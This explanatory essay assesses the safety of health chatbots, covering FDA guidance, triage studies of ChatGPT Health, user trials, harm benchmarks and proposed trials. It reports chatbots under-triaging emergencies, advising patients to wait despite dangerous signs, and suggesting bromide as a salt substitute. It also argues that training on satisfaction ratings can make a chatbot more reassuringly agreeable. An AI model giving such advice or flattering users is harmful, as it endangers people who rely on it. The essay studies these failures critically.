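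The FDA revised two related guidance documents on software on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. One covers clinical decision support. Congress exempted some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. The FDA will now also ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, according to The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Software that gives the same recommendation to a patient does not qualify for the exemption.

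The other document covers general wellness products, such as sleep trackers. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* explains that the FDA kept its 2019 policy of not regulating these products if they pose little risk. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) adds that the new version exempts certain wearables that take measurements non-invasively. On the same day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

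A chatbot that suggests a walk after dinner fits the wellness policy. When the same chatbot interprets someone's chest pain, it fits neither policy, because it is advising a patient about a possible disease. If device rules still don't apply to it, that is because its maker does not offer it for diagnosis, and nobody has had to show that the risk is low. OpenAI promotes its models' progress in recognising when someone needs urgent care, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that diagnosis is not the purpose. The FDA's August discussion paper left open which generative AI tools count as devices.

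Lawyers disagree about how much the January revisions changed. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that they give companies more flexibility in some areas but are not a wholesale revision. For general chatbots, the older principle that regulation depends on a product's intended use probably matters more than anything the FDA changed in January.

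### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, producing 960 responses. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and gender, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

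ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of its responses to emergencies. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. In one case, it described the signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation and then advised the patient to wait. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. It also unnecessarily sent about 65% of the non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to Digital Health Insights (2026).

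Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift towards less urgent care when symptoms were played down. If 10% of answers would otherwise have understated the urgency, that odds ratio would raise the share to about 57%. This is worrying because relatives often say that symptoms are probably nothing. ChatGPT Health also showed its crisis messages inconsistently when patients described suicidal thoughts. The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender.

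All 960 responses came from 60 cases, so a few difficult emergencies could account for much of the 52%. The researchers also wrote the messages, so the figure does not show how often real users get dangerous advice. Even so, a developer could have run this test in a few days, before release.

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave a similar test to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, and its mistakes tended towards caution. Language models therefore need not miss half of the emergencies, though a more cautious tool will usually send more people to hospital needlessly.

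### When members of the public use the chatbot

Testing chatbots on written cases leaves out the person asking. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised study, led by the University of Oxford, of what difference that person makes. They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked.

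When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Most of the models' ability to identify conditions was therefore lost when people used them. Someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter may leave out the important one, or may choose the wrong condition from the model's list of possibilities. The models also sometimes gave very different advice after small changes in wording, as The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes. A benchmark of complete, well-written cases would not have revealed these problems.

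The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly. But the gap of 60 percentage points is so large that a developer should test a new model with people rather than assume it has closed the gap.

### Potential for severe harm in 100 cases

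The NOHARM benchmark measures how dangerous an AI system's advice would be if someone followed it exactly. Wu and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) built it from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, changing details so that nobody could recognise the patients. The benchmark has ten cases in each of ten specialties, plus ten variants of every case.

1. The researchers collected 4,249 actions that someone might recommend, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to hospital.
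2. Three physicians rated each action. They judged whether it was appropriate and how much harm could come from taking it or leaving it out.
3. Each AI system wrote a plan for each case, and grading software compared the plan with the rated actions.
4. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had given the action the most extreme rating.

In the latest version, from July 2026, the researchers tested 20 general models and four tools for clinicians. The table shows some of the results, including figures that Klaus and MacCarthy reproduce for individual systems.

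| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA (for clinicians) | 2.9% |
| OpenEvidence (for clinicians) | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and a patient is even less likely than a doctor to notice one.

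The results do not directly show how often chatbots give ordinary users harmful advice, although Klaus and MacCarthy take them to mean that even the best general model gives potentially very harmful advice almost one time in ten. The cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and most questions to ChatGPT are probably easier. The grading software was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the plan only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. Wu and colleagues say the rates do not measure how often such events happen in practice. On the other hand, a doctor wrote each question and included the relevant facts, some of which patients would often leave out.

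With only 100 underlying cases, a 9% rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance. The clinicians' tools, which search medical literature before they answer, have a larger advantage. Klaus and MacCarthy argue that the public should have access to something similar. That may help, but the ranking depends on the test. Wu and colleagues cite a paper by Vishwanath and colleagues in which general-purpose models outperformed clinical tools on other medical benchmarks.

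Wu and colleagues also gave 101 US generalist physicians six cases each: two to answer without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they chose. GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored lower than the leading models did alone. As in the Oxford study, people did not make full use of the model. Many physicians left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had included all of its recommendations, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4.

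This comparison does not show that a chatbot is safer than a visit to the doctor. Complete written plans scored higher, and a busy physician may do things in the clinic without writing them down. The physicians were also answering questions outside their specialties and could not examine anyone.

### Tests of newer models

OpenAI says its models have improved a great deal since the January launch. At a July briefing covered by Fierce Healthcare, Ashley Alexander, its vice president for health products, said the latest GPT-5 models correctly recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoided unnecessary emergency referrals 99% of the time. These figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations. Independent researchers would need to test the models on about 300 emergency cases without a single miss to confirm that they miss fewer than 1% of emergencies.

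Even 99% accuracy would leave many mistakes at this scale. Suppose 10 million people a week describe symptoms to ChatGPT and one in 100 of them has an emergency. A chatbot that misses 1% of emergencies would miss 1,000 a week. At the 52% miss rate in the test of the January product, it would miss 52,000. If the chatbot that misses 1% also wrongly sent 1% of the other people to hospital, that would be 99,000 people, as many as it correctly sent there.

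*MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, an independent benchmark from Cortico that covers more recent models, scored 20 models on 900 cases. According to Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, completely missing a serious condition counts seven times as much against a model as sending someone with a harmless one for urgent care. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 73.5, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol could be due to chance. Sending every patient for urgent care and always naming the right danger would score 42.7, which is lower than the best models but far higher than Llama 3.1 8B, which scored −116.6.

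This is encouraging, but half of the score comes from serious cases, which are much rarer among real users. A ratio of seven also implies that people should seek urgent care only if their risk of a serious condition is above 12.5%, but many would want a lower threshold. Cortico is a small developer, and its rankings have been unstable. Llama 4 Maverick came second in the first version of this benchmark but last among the 20 general models in NOHARM.

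In *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, Houston (2026) reports that a fifth of the answers in a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". Mass General Brigham describes a study of 21 models that received the facts of 29 published cases in stages, as a doctor would. The models usually reached the right final diagnosis, but all of them failed more than 80% of the time to list the right diagnoses to consider. Someone at home with early symptoms needs that list more than a diagnosis based on test results they don't have.

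### Why use reveals so few of the mistakes

A chatbot's mistakes in medical advice can be severe, and there is usually no clinician to catch them. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people for *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, and 63 had used chatbots for health information. Of these, 30 followed the advice and only 12 cross-checked it. Chatbot users followed advice less often than users of search engines and health websites, but they also cross-checked it less often. In the expected-harm formula, the number of uses, the severity of errors and the chance that an error goes uncaught can all be high, so safety depends mostly on keeping errors rare.

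The company also seldom learns what happened. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old who read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. He ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. ChatGPT's logs could have shown a question about chloride and no complaint. In July, a man in Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed his care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The court has to decide whether that is true, but a lawsuit a year after the event is a slow way to learn of a possible mistake.

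If someone asks a chatbot about a headache and their connected medical record later shows a stroke, OpenAI could in principle compare the advice with the diagnosis. It has promised not to train on those records, but it could ask volunteers for permission to use them to measure safety. The results would still exclude people who never connect a record or never see a doctor.

Satisfaction is a particularly poor substitute for these outcomes. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about chest pain, 20 of them are having a heart attack, and it tells everyone to rest. The other 980 feel better the next day and have good reason to be pleased. A chatbot that sent all 1,000 to hospital would save lives but annoy most of its users. The first chatbot would get higher ratings, and training on those ratings could make it even more reassuring, much as ratings probably helped to make GPT-4o too agreeable.

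### The case for keeping chatbots available

Many people have no doctor to ask, or can't see one soon. Alexander argued at the July briefing that the average US appointment lasts less than 15 minutes and leaves patients to make sense of scattered information by themselves. A chatbot can explain a test result in plain language at any hour and answer follow-up questions. If regulators stopped chatbots from discussing health, many people would use a search engine or do nothing instead of seeing a doctor.

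Wu and colleagues also compared AI advice with doing nothing, and every model they tested had less potential for severe harm. This supports access for people who have a serious problem and no other help. But the patients in the study's cases were already under a doctor's care, so they were unlikely to go untreated. And for someone at home with a mild symptom, doing nothing is often right. A web search is a fairer comparison for most users, and the Oxford study found that chatbots had no benefit over one.

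Supporters also argue that models improve too quickly for old studies to count against them, and there is some evidence for this. OpenAI reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its own test of difficult health tasks. When Illingworth put the salt question to four chatbots in October, none repeated the bromide advice, though he found that their answers to health questions left things out. But improvement on one medical test does not guarantee fewer dangerous omissions. In the NOHARM results, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same rate of potential severe harm, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

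Whether a chatbot helps overall depends on what its users would have done without it. For example, of the seriously ill users who ask about their illness and would otherwise have stayed at home, it might persuade half to see a doctor, but of those who would have seen a doctor anyway, it might persuade one in ten to stay at home.

| Of 100 seriously ill users, number who would have stayed at home anyway | Extra people who see a doctor | People who now stay at home | Net effect |
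|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 4 | 26 more get care |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 4 fewer get care |

At these rates, the chatbot does more good than harm if more than one in six users would otherwise have stayed at home. It could therefore help people without a doctor but harm those who have one.

### What evidence would decide

Researchers could measure these rates by recruiting people who describe new symptoms to a chatbot. They could ask each person, both before and after reading the answer, what they plan to do. Two weeks later, they could ask what happened and, with permission, check medical records. This would show how often chatbot answers lead people to see a doctor or decide against it, and what was wrong with the people who stayed at home.

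A randomised trial would give stronger evidence. Researchers could give volunteers either the chatbot's answer or ordinary search results, then compare how many people with serious conditions reached care too late. Both groups would need the same warning about obvious danger signs, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial. If 1% of volunteers reached care too late after a search, detecting a fall to 0.8% would take about 70,000 people. If one in 1,000 of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day agreed to take part, OpenAI could recruit that many in two days.

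If people who used the chatbot reached care at least as quickly, without many more needless visits, the case for leaving it widely available would be strong. If they reached care later, the developer should stop it from judging symptoms until a new version passed the same test. The chatbot could still explain medical test results and help people prepare for appointments, tasks that carry different risks. The researchers should report results separately for people with and without a regular doctor.

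Companies have little reason to run such a trial voluntarily, because a bad result would hurt sales and a good one might look like a claim to diagnose disease. The FDA could demand evidence only if it treated the chatbot as a device. In the Florida case, the plaintiff has asked the court to stop ChatGPT Health from operating until independent evaluators find it safe.

A model might also be replaced before a trial of it ended, so each new version would need a quicker check. Before every major release, an outside group could test the chatbot on a secret set of emergencies, with people playing the patients. Wu and colleagues, who keep 70% of their cases private, showed why secrecy matters. When they deliberately trained a small model on the public cases, it scored almost perfectly on those and clearly worse on the private ones.
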